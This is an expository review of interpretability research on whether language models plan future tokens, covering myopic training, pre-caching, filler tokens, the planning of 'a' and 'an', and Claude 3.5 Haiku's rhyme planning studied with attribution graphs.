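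Wu and colleagues found a similar effect in multiplication, using models with the architecture of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. When multiplying a four-digit number by an eight-digit one, the ordinary model got the whole answer right 99 percent of the time and the myopic model 26 percent. So transformers can learn to pre-cache from next-token training when the task requires it, though ordinary text might not require it very often.

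### The cost of myopic training in ordinary text

Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch on 4.6 million passages from MS MARCO, a reading-comprehension dataset, with each passage cut to 64 tokens. Besides the ordinary and myopic models, they trained a "local myopic" model to estimate the local myopia bonus, and a model with no access to earlier positions. The last column below converts each loss into the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the right tokens, which is e to the power of minus the loss.

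| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 | 3.8% |
| Myopic | 3.40 | 3.3% |
| Local myopic | 3.26 | 3.8% |
| No access to the past | 5.33 | 0.5% |

The myopia gap is 0.12 and the local myopia bonus is 0.02. Access to earlier tokens lowers the ordinary model's loss by 2.05, and the myopic model gets 94 percent of that improvement even though nothing in its training rewards preparing for later tokens. Wu and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 mostly relies on breadcrumbs.

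That seems right as a description of the average, but I would not treat the two small numbers as the same kind of evidence.

The bonus measures how much pre-caching worsens the next prediction, and the gap measures how much it helps the model as a whole. A bonus near zero therefore shows that pre-caching does little harm to the next prediction, which could be true even of a model that does a fair amount of it, if the model has spare capacity. The gap is the better measure of how much pre-caching matters. At 0.12, it shows a modest effect, with the myopic model typically giving the right token a probability about 11 percent lower.

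The losses at different positions also suggest that the gap reflects preparation. In a test on books, the myopic model did better than the ordinary one at the start of a passage, where there are few earlier tokens to use, but quickly fell behind as the number of earlier tokens grew.

Wu and colleagues then tested whether the gap depends on model size, using Pythia models from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters and 10 million sequences from the Pile. The gap grew with size from the 70-million-parameter model upward, and they judge that pre-caching is no longer negligible in the largest models.

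These runs began from pretrained checkpoints because the dataset was too small to train the larger models from scratch. Starting from checkpoints makes the size of the gap harder to interpret. The checkpoints came from ordinary training, so they may already have contained pre-caching that a short myopic run did not remove, which would make the gap too small. Or myopic training may have disrupted models that relied on pre-caching without giving them time to find a good alternative, which would make the gap too large. If larger models rely more on pre-caching, this disruption could account for some of the gap's growth with model size.

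However, an informal experiment suggests the same thing. janus reports training four ordinary and four myopic transformers of 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, with training settings tuned separately for each kind. Myopic training worsened performance minimally at the smallest size and more as size increased. janus gives no figures and warns against treating the result as strong evidence.

Wu and colleagues trained only on sequences of 64 tokens. These can hold a couplet, but they are too short for a model to prepare for something several paragraphs later.

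### Direct, pre-cached and shared gradients

The myopia gap describes a whole model. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, instead ask which part of the training signal produced a particular feature. They choose one hidden state, at position i after layer k, and divide the gradient according to how each loss reaches the weights:

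∇L = ∇L(direct) + ∇L(pre-cached) + ∇L(shared)

The direct part comes from the next-token loss at position i and passes through the chosen state. The pre-cached part also passes through that state, but it comes from the losses at later positions, which use the state through attention. The shared part does not pass through the state.

A transformer uses the same weights at every position. If a computation improves the prediction at position 40, training strengthens the weights that perform it. Those weights then also perform it at position 10, even if the result doesn't help predict the next token there or any later token. Rofin and colleagues call this circuit sharing.

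To separate the parts, they compute each loss's gradient twice, once normally and once treating the chosen state as a constant. The second gradient is the shared part. Subtracting it from the first gives the direct part for the loss at position i and the pre-cached part for the later losses.

Circuit sharing makes it harder to distinguish pre-caching from breadcrumbs. A state can contain information that is useless for predicting its own next token because the same information helps predict the next token at other positions. Later positions can then use that information. Myopic training does not prevent this, so even a model with no myopia gap could hold a good deal of information that helps only with later tokens.

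Rofin and colleagues tested the idea on two toy tasks, each with ten random tokens followed by ten that depend on them. In Majority, the second half repeats the most frequent token from the first half. In Conditioned Majority, it repeats the token that most often followed "A" in the first half. If the first half is A B C A B A C B A B, then B follows "A" three times and C once, so the second half is ten Bs.

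The natural solution to Conditioned Majority is for each position to record whether the token before it was "A", so that later positions can find the right tokens to count. That record doesn't help predict the next token in the first half, because the tokens there are random. Rofin and colleagues blocked pre-caching with myopic training, and blocked circuit sharing by using separate weights for the two halves. Models with either or both restrictions still solved Majority with at least 96 percent accuracy. On Conditioned Majority, myopic training reduced accuracy to 76 percent, while separate weights alone did not reduce it.

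In ordinary text, unlike in this task, the previous token is useful for predicting the next one, so recording it at each position helps even a myopic model with its immediate prediction. Later positions can then use the record as a breadcrumb. This may partly explain why myopic training fails badly on artificial tasks but does little harm to GPT-2's performance.

### What produces a model of the Othello board?

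Rofin and colleagues next studied OthelloGPT, a transformer that learns to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. Earlier research found that such models represent the board, though not very reliably. In any position, only some squares affect which moves are legal, so a model could predict the next move perfectly while ignoring the rest.

The model represented both the relevant and the irrelevant squares, though probes recovered the relevant ones better. To find out why, Rofin and colleagues trained the model, used probes to find the direction that represents each square, and repeated the training run exactly. At every step of the second run, they measured how far each part of the gradient moved the representation toward its final form. The table gives 95 percent confidence intervals for the totals, where a positive number means that part of the gradient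 helped form the representation.

| Part of the gradient | Squares that affect legal moves | Squares that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

For the irrelevant squares, the direct part had no clear effect. The model learned them through pre-caching and circuit sharing, and circuit sharing seems to have contributed more. This result comes from a single training run and 16 central squares, but it illustrates how a model can store facts about how a game will continue without much training pressure to prepare for it.

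### Computation on tokens that carry no information

Researchers can also look for preparation in filler tokens, such as a row of dots between a question and its answer. Predicting that a dot follows a dot requires no arithmetic, so any arithmetic a model does there can only help it predict later tokens. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a small transformer to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero. It reached 100 percent accuracy with dots and failed without them. But it learned to use the dots only when its training also included worked solutions whose steps could run in parallel.

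Wu and colleagues found signs that the benefit of padding depends on pre-caching. They trained models to multiply numbers of up to five digits, with zeros added as padding. More padding improved the ordinary model's accuracy, but the myopic model's accuracy at multiplying two five-digit numbers fell from 39 to 5 percent. They suspect that the myopic model did no useful computation on the zeros and that the extra length made the relevant digits harder to find.

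Language models released before 2024 did not benefit from filler tokens, but more recent ones do. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that filler raised the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on competition mathematics from 45 to 51 percent when it had to answer without written reasoning. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) studied the internal representations of two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. When asked for the age at which Mozart died plus 93, for example, the models represented the age at the filler positions. Replacing the stored keys and values at those positions with those from a question about a different fact made the models much more likely to give that question's answer. In DeepSeek V3, filler raised accuracy on such questions from 54 to about 72 percent.

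This is clear evidence that large models do work at one position that only helps at a later one. It is weaker evidence that training rewarded them for doing so, because ordinary text seldom contains a question, a row of dots and then an answer. Brauer and colleagues also found that the computation on the dots resembled the one the model normally performs at the answer position, spread over more positions. Circuit sharing would produce this resemblance, although they did not test where the ability came from. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) traces the ability to pretraining and finds that smaller models benefit more, which is hard to reconcile with the failure of the older models.

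### Why is the gap so much larger for children's stories?

Rofin and colleagues also repeated the myopic comparison on language, using TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. The ordinary models reached an average loss of 2.53 and the myopic ones 3.29. This gap of 0.76 is more than six times the one Wu and colleagues found for GPT-2. Rofin and colleagues concluded from it that coherent text generation requires pre-caching.

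Size alone can't explain the difference, at least not in the way the Pythia results would suggest. The four layers of the TinyStories models had about 0.8 million weights in total, roughly a hundredth of the number in GPT-2's layers. If the gap grew with size, these models should have had a very small one.

Depth may matter more. GPT-2 has twelve layers, so if an earlier position has not prepared something, a later one may still have enough layers to compute it when needed. A four-layer model is less able to do this, like the two-layer models in the sine task. No experiment has tested this, but the gap might be large in very shallow models, shrink as depth makes preparation less necessary, and grow again in large models that have learned more elaborate computations.

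The two groups also seem to have implemented myopic training differently. Wu and colleagues cut the gradient before the model turns earlier states into keys and values, so later losses still train the weights that compute them. Rofin and colleagues describe cutting it afterwards. In that version, those weights learn only from each position's attention to itself, so the model gets much less training in making earlier states easy to find and use. Some of the 0.76 may therefore come from poorer retrieval rather than lost preparation.

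The training runs differed as well. The TinyStories models trained for only 1,000 steps on 256,000 short extracts, while GPT-2 trained on 4.6 million passages. If myopic models merely learn more slowly, a short run exaggerates the gap. The stories may also matter because they repeat the same few names and objects, and a model that has stored useful information about these can predict them better.

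The difference in implementation is probably the most serious problem, because it changes what the gap measures. Until someone trains the same model on the same text both ways, the TinyStories result is a weak reason to revise the conclusion about GPT-2.

The experiment also showed which features depend on pre-caching, a result that relies less on the size of the gap. Probes recovered parts of speech and grammatical relations about equally well from ordinary and myopic models. The exception was how far through the story a token came. In the middle layers of the ordinary models, the pre-cached part of the gradient contributed more to this feature than the direct part. Pre-caching seems unnecessary for simple grammar but may help with some broader properties of a text.

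### Features with delayed effects in Gemma 2 2B

Repeating the training of a large model to trace its features would be very expensive. For Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, Rofin and colleagues therefore estimated the balance between pre-cached and direct influence from the finished model. They took features from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that works much like a transcoder but reconstructs a hidden state instead of a layer's output. For each feature, they found texts where it was highly active, removed it at the token where it peaked, and measured how much each later prediction changed. If dⱼ is the change in the prediction of token j, and the feature is at position i, then

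Q(w) = (dᵢ₊₂ + dᵢ₊₃ + …) / dᵢ₊₁

where w is the feature's direction. If removing a feature changes the next prediction by 0.2 and the following ones by 0.1 in total, Q is 0.5. A feature for the article "An" had a Q of 0.011, so it affected almost nothing except the next token. At the other extreme, a feature for class and method definitions in computer code had a Q of about 13,700.

Among the 14,565 features they analysed, those related to code, mathematics or text structure were unusually common at both extremes. Code plausibly needs delayed information, since an opening bracket or a function's name can matter many tokens later. But Q is a ratio, so it can also be very large because its denominator is tiny. If the next token is nearly certain, as it often is in code, removing a feature can hardly change that prediction, and even a small effect on later predictions produces a high Q.

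Q is also an indirect measure of training. Its derivation assumes that the model fits its data perfectly, and it describes only parameter values close to the finished model's. A feature could have developed because it helped with the next token and only later begun to help with tokens further ahead.

### Do pre-cached features explain look-ahead?

*Future Lens* found that later tokens can be predicted from hidden states, and Wu and colleagues introduced pre-caching as a possible reason. If pre-caching is the main reason, features with a high Q should help most with these predictions. Rofin and colleagues tested this by training linear maps on Gemma's hidden states to predict tokens up to five positions ahead. They then measured how closely each feature's direction matched the directions the maps mainly relied on.

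The correlation with Q was negative at every distance, meaning that features that mostly affect the next token contributed more to look-ahead than features with delayed effects. Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs. It supports the suspicion that much of the look-ahead in ordinary text is a by-product of predicting the next token, as in the "New York" example.

Probing a model's state for later outputs is a poor way to measure how common pre-caching is, because a linear probe that looks for finished tokens will tend to miss information stored for use in a later computation. In the sine task, the models relied almost entirely on pre-caching, but a single stored sine predicts any later output poorly. It is only one of ten numbers in the sum, and the switch that determines whether the sum matters is still unknown at that point. A probe looking for later outputs in that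 state would find little, even though the state was essential for producing them.

The maps were also trained on general text, so they give more weight to directions that are often useful. A feature that perfectly indicates a later word, but only in verse, would barely affect them. The negative correlation is a pattern across thousands of features, so individual features may be exceptions.

### Can an average rule out planning a rhyme?

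The same difficulty applies to the myopia gap. Suppose one token in 10,000 is a rhyme, and preparing for it makes a model assign the right word about seven times as much probability. This lowers the loss on that token by about 2, a large improvement, but lowers the average loss by only 0.0002. An experiment that reports losses to two decimal places could not detect it. A small gap on ordinary text therefore can't rule out planning in poetry, and a larger gap would not show that poetry was responsible.

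Rare situations provide less training signal, so a model might never learn to prepare for them. In the sine task, however, the models learned to store values that they would use only about one time in ten, so rarity alone doesn't always prevent it. But those models had no good alternative, whereas a language model at the end of a line of verse can look back at the word it has to rhyme with and work out a rhyme then.

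The gap also can't settle the matter for a more basic reason, which is that myopic training still rewards anticipating later tokens when that improves the next prediction. It removes only the incentive to compute things that help only later. janus gives the example of chess, where predicting a strong player's next move may require working out how the opponent will reply. Similarly, a poet with a rhyme in mind chooses the earlier words to suit it, so a model that guesses the rhyme can predict those words better too. This incentive comes from the diagonal of the gradient, so a model could have no myopia gap and still represent "accountant" to decide between "a" and "an".

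## Does a model pick the noun before it writes "a" or "an"?

The choice between "a" and "an" may be the shortest test of planning. It depends on the first sound of the next word, so a model that chooses well must have some information about a word it has not written. The model can anticipate the noun and choose the article in the same forward pass, so it doesn't have to store anything at an earlier position.

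### From "financial records" to "an"

Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on prompts that describe something and stop just before naming it. One prompt reads "Someone who studies living organisms is a biologist. Someone who handles financial records is". The first sentence is an example, included because without one the models tend to continue in some other way. The largest model continues with "an".

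In the feature circuit for this prompt, features for accountants and accounting are active at the final "is". They feed into features that make "accountant", or its opening letters "acc", a more likely output. These in turn activate features that promote "an", which the model writes one step before "accountant".

To test whether this holds beyond one diagram, Hanna and Ameisen used 458 descriptions of professions and objects, of which 353 call for "a" and 105 for "an". They counted a feature as a planning feature only if it was active at the last word of the prompt and either promoted the expected noun or had that noun in five of the ten texts that activated it most.

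When a model had chosen the right article, setting its planning features to zero made "an" less likely in the cases that called for it. When a model had chosen the wrong article, multiplying the features by five made "an" much more likely. Neither change had much effect in the cases that called for "a". As a control, the same changes were made to randomly chosen features. Zeroing those occasionally did some harm, but multiplying them didn't help.

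All five models chose "a" correctly more than 80 percent of the time, but only the 14-billion-parameter model did as well on "an". The two smallest models always wrote "a". The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models fell in between, and they had far fewer planning features active when they failed on "an" than when they succeeded. Multiplying the activations of the features that were active often helped, so these two models seem to have the link from noun to article but represent the noun too weakly.

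### Why "a" needs no plan

*Automated Postediting of Documents* found that, in 40 megabytes of *Wall Street Journal* text, "a" made up 28.2 percent of all uses of "a", "an" and "the", while "an" made up 4.6 percent. A writer who needs an indefinite article and knows nothing about the next word would therefore be right 86 percent of the time with "a". Anticipating "biologist" only confirms that guess, so a model can still default to "a" if researchers remove its features for "biologist". Anticipating "accountant" has to override that default for the model to write "an".

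A rough calculation shows how much this takes. Suppose a model puts a share c of its probability on "accountant" and relies on the newspaper frequencies for everything else. Leaving "the" aside, the probability of "an" is

P(an) = c + 0.14 (1 − c)

This exceeds one half only if c is above about 0.42. A small model could give "accountant" a probability of 30 percent, more than any other noun, and still be right to prefer "a", so writing "a" is poor evidence that a model has not anticipated the noun.

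Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the smaller models could produce the expected nouns at all. Given the right article, models above 4 billion parameters produced the expected noun more than 80 percent of the time, and even the smallest did moderately well. But "an" already rules out most nouns, so this test doesn't measure how much probability the models assigned to the expected noun before the article appeared.

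### Does the noun feature raise "an" directly?

A simpler mechanism than this circuit might explain the evidence. The "accountant" feature adds a vector to the residual stream, and that vector might happen to point partly toward the token "an". If something else in the model promotes both "a" and "an" whenever an article should come next, this small push would be enough to make the model choose "an".

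To test this, Hanna and Ameisen changed the planning features as before but froze all the other features, so that the change could affect the output only directly. Zeroing the planning features then did less harm, and multiplying them by five lowered the probability of the correct article as often as it raised it. Most of the effect must therefore pass through other features.

They also used the planning features to steer models that were continuing children's stories. The models often wrote the noun but seldom put "a" or "an" before it, which is further evidence that these features don't promote articles by themselves. The result also suggests that the planned noun affects the article mainly where the text already calls for one.

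The noun presumably influences the article through information about its sound. Kim and Lee trained a classifier to tell from a token's input vector whether the token takes "a" or "an". They trained it only on words whose spelling gives the right answer, such as "banana" and "apple", and tested it on exceptions such as "hour" and "university". It classified all 41 exceptions correctly for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, 39 of 41 for a Qwen model of the same size, and 49 of 50 for a Gemma model with 1 billion. When they removed the single direction that the classifier used, a new classifier did no better than chance.

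They then looked for this sound direction in the hidden state from which the model chooses the article. A linear map like those in *Future Lens* predicted the following word from that state, and at the best layer its top five guesses included the right word about 90 percent of the time. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model the figure was 82 percent, compared with 45 percent when they tried the same thing at random places in the text. Using this map in reverse, Kim and Lee found the direction s in the earlier state that corresponds to the sound of the coming word. They replaced the state's component along s with the average value α for the opposite article:

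h′ = h − (h · s) s + α s

At the best layer, this switched the article in roughly 84 to 90 percent of cases in the three small models and 86 percent in the large one.

These effects are large, but they appear only in the last few layers, where the model has probably already chosen an article. A vowel sound almost always follows "an", so a map trained to predict the next word could get the sound from the article choice alone. The direction s might then partly represent the choice of "an", and changing it would switch the article without involving the noun. The tests on planning features are less open to this objection because Hanna and Ameisen selected them by their connection to the noun.

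### Is "an accountant" a single stored phrase?

A model might also treat "an accountant" as one word that takes several tokens. Starting it with "an" would then need no more planning than starting "accountant" with "acc".

To address the possibility that models store whole phrases, Hanna and Ameisen use a task in which the coming word is a number. After "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the model should write "is", because the answer is 1. They find it much less plausible that a model stores "is 1 dog left" as a phrase. On 360 such problems, every model was reliable on "are". The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models were also perfect on "is", while the 4-billion-parameter model scored just below chance and the two smallest mostly failed. Zeroing the planning features hurt performance and multiplying them improved it, again only for the less common form.

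The smaller models failed to choose the right verb even though they could do the subtraction. When the researchers supplied the wrong verb, these models still gave the right number, producing sentences such as "there are 1 dog". They either did the subtraction too late to help with the verb or didn't use the result. The 14-billion-parameter model was much less accurate after a wrong verb, and after "is" it tended to write "1" whatever the correct answer was.

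"There is 1" is itself a common sequence, so the dog example alone doesn't dispose of stored phrases. Two other results make the case stronger. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the wrong article, the best models still produced the expected noun 30 to 40 percent of the time, which is hard to explain if the noun comes as a unit with its article. And Kim and Lee tested nouns that cannot be part of any stored phrase, because they invented them. They asked models to translate a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a …", in which the noun was a token with an artificial vector:

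z(α) = z̃ + α d

Here d is the sound direction, and z̃ is a random vector that resembles those of ordinary words but has no component along d. The models almost always chose "a" when α had the value typical of consonant words, and mostly chose "an" when it had the value typical of vowel words. This shows that they apply something like a general rule about sounds to a noun they have yet to write in English, though they did not have to come up with the noun, because it was already in the prompt.

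### Agreement in Spanish and Chinese

The results were much weaker in Spanish, where the article depends on the noun's grammatical gender. Hanna and Ameisen used 411 descriptions such as "El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es" (the sea animal with eight tentacles is), which should continue with "el pulpo" (the octopus). The models were fairly good at "el", the slightly more common answer, but none got "la" right more than 60 percent of the time. Changing the planning features had little effect, mainly because so few were active. Those few responded to the English noun, which has no gender.

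Hanna and Ameisen suggest this may be because Qwen-3 is not very capable in languages other than English and Chinese. Kim and Lee had more success with models built for French and Italian. Their steering switched 75 percent of choices between "le" or "la" and "l'" in French, and 66 percent of choices between "un" and "uno" in Italian. But those choices depend on sound, so the results don't show that models also plan for gender.

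In Chinese, a measure word goes between a number and a noun, like "loaf" in "one loaf of bread", and the right one depends on the noun. Hanna and Ameisen took ten sentences that stop just before the measure word. In each sentence, they turned down the planning features and turned up those from another sentence. The models then wrote the measure word that fits the other sentence's noun in 20 to 52 percent of cases, and larger models generally did so more often. The direct route accounted for about half of this effect, more than in English. One possible reason is that some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns, so a feature for the noun promotes them anyway. With only ten sentences, the result is suggestive at best.

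### Steering the answer to a question

Maar and colleagues studied the same choice without transcoders, in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They paired nouns that take different articles, such as "elephant" and "whale", and collected questions that suggest one or the other. To steer a model from "elephant" to "whale", they added a vector computed from the two sets of questions, as they had for rhymes. They tried adding it at the question's last word, the question mark and the line break after it, and kept the position and layer that worked best.

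In all 23 models, steering changed the article in the expected direction. For example, a model steered toward "whale" on an elephant question wrote "an" less often and "a" more often. Steering changed the noun less reliably. When the question strongly suggested one noun, steering toward another produced that noun much less often than a question about it would have. Steering worked better on neutral questions such as "What large mammal is endangered?"

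The best place to steer was usually the last word of the question, although for Llama and Qwen models on neutral questions it was the question mark. The model's state at the last word contains much of the question's meaning, so adding a vector derived from whale questions there may have the same effect as changing the question. The model might then not work out "whale" until it starts to answer. *Where's the Plan?* found something similar in couplets, where most open models keep relying on the last word of the first line instead of moving the information to a later planning site. The article results are therefore good evidence that the choice of article depends on the answer, but much weaker evidence that the model had picked the answer by the end of the question.

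A smaller experiment addressed the related doubt that steering might change the earlier word without involving the planned one. Maar and colleagues asked Gemma3 27B questions whose answer was always 1 or 3, such as "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?", and started the answer with "Now there". Without steering, the model answered almost perfectly. When they steered the model toward 1 on questions whose answer was 3, it wrote "is" 9.4 percent of the time and "1" 9.0 percent. On the question about keys, it wrote "is" 93 percent of the time and "1" 58 percent.

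If the model had only switched verbs and then picked a number to match, giving it the word "is" should have had the same effect. It never wrote "1" when given "is", so the steering vector did sometimes carry the number itself. However, the test set had only ten questions for each answer, and if the one about keys was among them, it accounts for nearly all of the 9.4 percent. Steering in the opposite direction changed "is" to "are" in 52.8 percent of cases but never changed the number to 3, which looks like a change of verb without a change of plan.

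### How large does a model have to be?

Hanna and Ameisen conclude that simple planning emerges in models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and becomes consistent at 14 billion. Maar and colleagues find planning in models from 1 billion parameters upward. Much of the disagreement comes from the experiments' different criteria for success.

| | Models | Test | Smallest model that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
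| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6 to 14 billion | Is "an" the model's first choice when it should be? | 14 billion, with partial success from 4 billion |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1 to 32 billion | Does steering change how often "a" and "an" appear? | 1 billion |
| Kim and Lee | Three models of 1 to 3 billion and one of 70 billion | Does steering switch an article that the model had right? | 1 billion |

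A model can pass the second test but fail the first. If anticipating "accountant" raises the probability of "an" from 5 to 30 percent, the noun affects the article, but the model's top prediction is still "a". Kim and Lee kept only passages in which the model's top prediction was right for both the article and the next word, so their results show that small models can match the article to the word that follows, but not how often they do.

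The prompts also differed. Maar and colleagues gave every model two examples, one with "a bicycle" and one with "an airplane", and used questions that at least two of three fairly small models had answered correctly. Hanna and Ameisen gave one example drawn at random from their data, and that example would have contained "a" about three times in four. This may have strengthened the small models' existing preference for "a".

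Instruction tuning, the further training that makes a model follow requests, has mixed effects. Maar and colleagues found that it made steering more effective on neutral questions. In the Qwen-3 family, the models without it were slightly better at "an" and much worse at "is".

The experiments consistently show a weaker effect in small models, but they don't show that planning begins at a particular size. The sharp rise in correct uses of "an" could come from a gradual increase in how confidently models anticipate the noun, because "an" becomes the first choice only once that confidence outweighs the preference for "a".

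## Did Claude 3.5 Haiku choose the rhyme before writing the line?

Choosing between "a" and "an" requires information about the next word, whereas a rhyme comes several words later, at the end of a line that also has to make sense. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhymes in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They asked for a rhyming couplet and supplied its first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". Taking the most probable token at each step, Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

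Haiku could have produced this line in two ways. It could have improvised, writing as far as "starving" without representing any particular ending, then finding a rhyme. Features for the sound of "grab it" and for carrots and hunger would have combined at the last word to favour "rabbit". Or it could have planned, representing "rabbit" before it began the line and choosing the other words to suit it.

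The line alone doesn't show whether Haiku planned the rhyme. Few words both follow "starving" and rhyme with "grab it", which suggests that Haiku chose "rabbit" in advance. But because the couplet is about a carrot, Haiku could easily have arrived at a starving animal without planning to. The researchers expected Haiku to improvise and, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, had set out to show that it didn't plan.

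### Building an attribution graph

To find which internal steps led to "rabbit", the researchers drew an attribution graph, a feature circuit like the one for "accountant". *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method.

It begins with a cross-layer transcoder, which in Haiku's case had 30 million features. If a(k) stands for the activity of the features at layer k, the transcoder's imitation of the feed-forward output at layer m adds up contributions from that layer and all earlier ones:

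ŷ(m) = W(1→m) a(1) + W(2→m) a(2) + … + W(m→m) a(m)

Only about a hundred features are active at any one token.

Replacing the feed-forward networks with these imitations gives a "replacement model" whose steps are easier to read, but it only roughly matches the original. For an 18-layer test model, the best replacement model chose the same next token as the original only half the time, on a test that left out the easiest tokens. The researchers therefore correct the replacement model separately for each prompt. They add back whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce, as "error nodes", and hold the attention patterns at their values from the original run. The corrected model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

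With attention fixed, the influence of one feature on another is a simple product. If feature s has activity a_s and connects to feature t with weight w(s→t), its contribution is

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

and the total input to t is the sum of all such contributions. A feature with activity 2 and a connection of weight 0.5, for example, contributes 1. These contributions are the arrows of the graph. A short prompt can produce millions of them, so software removes the least influential parts. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and costs about 20 percent of the behaviour that the graph explains. The researchers then group similar features by hand and label each group.

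The graph has the same gaps as other feature circuits. It can't trace the computation back through error nodes, and it can't show why the model moved information from one position to another. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the graphs to cover the second gap.

A matching output doesn't guarantee matching steps, either. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a small artificial network, where the transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that gave the same result. An error of this kind would hide steps in the graph for the poem, but it is less likely to have invented the chain of steps that the graph does contain. Lindsey and colleagues treat their graphs as hypotheses and test them by changing features in Haiku itself.

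### From the sound of "it" to "rabbit"

Working back from the output "rabbit", the researchers found that an important part of the circuit was at the line break, which is a token of its own between the two lines. The path runs as follows:

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the word "it" at the end of the first line activates features for rhyming with "eet", "it" or "et". At the line break, before the model writes the next line, these activate features for the candidate words "rabbit" and "habit". These in turn lead to a "say rabbit" feature at the end of the second line, and the model outputs "rabbit".

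Before Haiku writes "His", features active at "it" activate features for rhyming sounds, which activate features for two words that would complete the rhyme, "rabbit" and "habit". Several words later, the features for both words help activate features that promote "rabbit" as the next output. The full graph also contains features for parts of the sound, such as the "ab" that "rabbit" shares with "grab".

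The "rabbit" and "habit" features were active only at the line break, whereas many features in Haiku stay active over a run of nearby tokens. Later positions therefore had to get the information from the line break through attention. Haiku seems to use line breaks to store other information too. In a different case study, features for harmful requests were often active at the line break after the user's message.

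The evidence so far concerns only the last word. To find out whether the plan also affected the words before it, Lindsey and colleagues drew a second graph, for the word "like". The same "rabbit" features appeared in it and promoted a group of features that are active before comparisons such as "like a", which give the line a natural place for an animal. This evidence suggests that Haiku wrote "like" partly because it planned to end the line with "rabbit".

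### Suppressing one word and injecting another

In their first interventions, the researchers kept the second line fixed up to "starving" and changed features only at the line break. They suppressed the features for the planned words and the rhyming sounds, or injected features for other words and sounds, and measured the probability of each possible last word. The changes strongly affected these probabilities. Since the words in between stayed the same, the effect must have reached the end of the line through attention.

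They next tested whether it mattered where they intervened. One token at a time, they suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected a feature for "green", which they had found in a separate poem. The last word changed only when they did this at the line break. If the feature only made "green" more likely wherever it was active, injecting it near the end of the line should have worked at least as well.

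The researchers also tested the word "like". When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku replaced "like" with a transition that suited "habit". This supports what the graph shows about how the plan affects the middle of the line.

They then had Haiku rewrite the whole second line, drawing 500 samples for each intervention. When they suppressed "rabbit", Haiku tended to write a line that ended sensibly in "habit". When they injected "green", it wrote a line that ended in "green" and made sense but no longer rhymed. In both cases the structure of the line changed along with its last word.

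All of these tests used one couplet. For a broader test, the researchers took a random sample of 25 poems and injected "rabbit" or "green" into each. Haiku ended its line with the injected word in 70 percent of cases. For example, without an injection, it followed "The silver moon casts its gentle light" with "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit", it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit".

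Other successes are less graceful. A poem about a bot named Claude "whose responses were never flawed" continued with "who tried to be helpful and green". One line listed as a success for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare". If that line counted toward the 70 percent, the figure includes near-synonyms. The line also suggests that the feature represents the animal as much as the word, although only the word would rhyme.

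### How often does Haiku plan?

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. For the other half, they suggest that the transcoder may not have had features for the words Haiku was planning, or that Haiku may not always plan. The graphs can't distinguish between these explanations, so Haiku could have planned in anywhere from about half of these poems to all of them.

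Besides poems, the paper covers other subjects, including mental arithmetic and a case where Haiku reasons backward from an answer the user suggested. The researchers say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present the published examples as existence proofs and call them "undoubtedly a biased sample", shaped by what their tools can detect.

Researchers who try many prompts and publish the clearest graphs can't show how common a mechanism is, but they can still show that it exists if their later tests could have failed. The tests here could have failed, because the researchers labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of their interventions, and suppressing "rabbit" might have left the line unchanged.

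Anthropic reports that understanding the graph for even a short prompt takes a few hours of human work, which makes a larger survey difficult. The graphs are also limited in what they can show. In a later review with researchers from four other organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compare them to "execution traces", which show how a model handled one input but not the general procedure behind it. So the graph for the carrot couplet can't show whether Haiku plans limericks, or couplets without such an obvious animal, in the same way.

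### What does injecting a word show?

The 70 percent is how often a line ended with the word that researchers had injected at the line break. It is not the share of poems in which Haiku plans, because the injection could work equally well on a poem for which Haiku would normally have represented no rhyme at the line break, as long as later positions use a rhyme represented there.

In most of the published examples, Haiku put the injected word at the end of the line, after other words that led up to it. An improvising model might also respond to an injected word, for example by treating "green" as a topic and writing about meadows, but then the word could appear anywhere in the line. By contrast, when Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, injected words at the line break in small open models, the injected word usually became the first word of the new line and did not change the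 rhyme.

So Haiku probably has a mechanism that takes a word represented at the line break and writes a line ending in it. Training probably wouldn't produce such a mechanism if the model never used it, but this is only a plausibility argument, and it doesn't show how often Haiku represents a word at the line break on its own.

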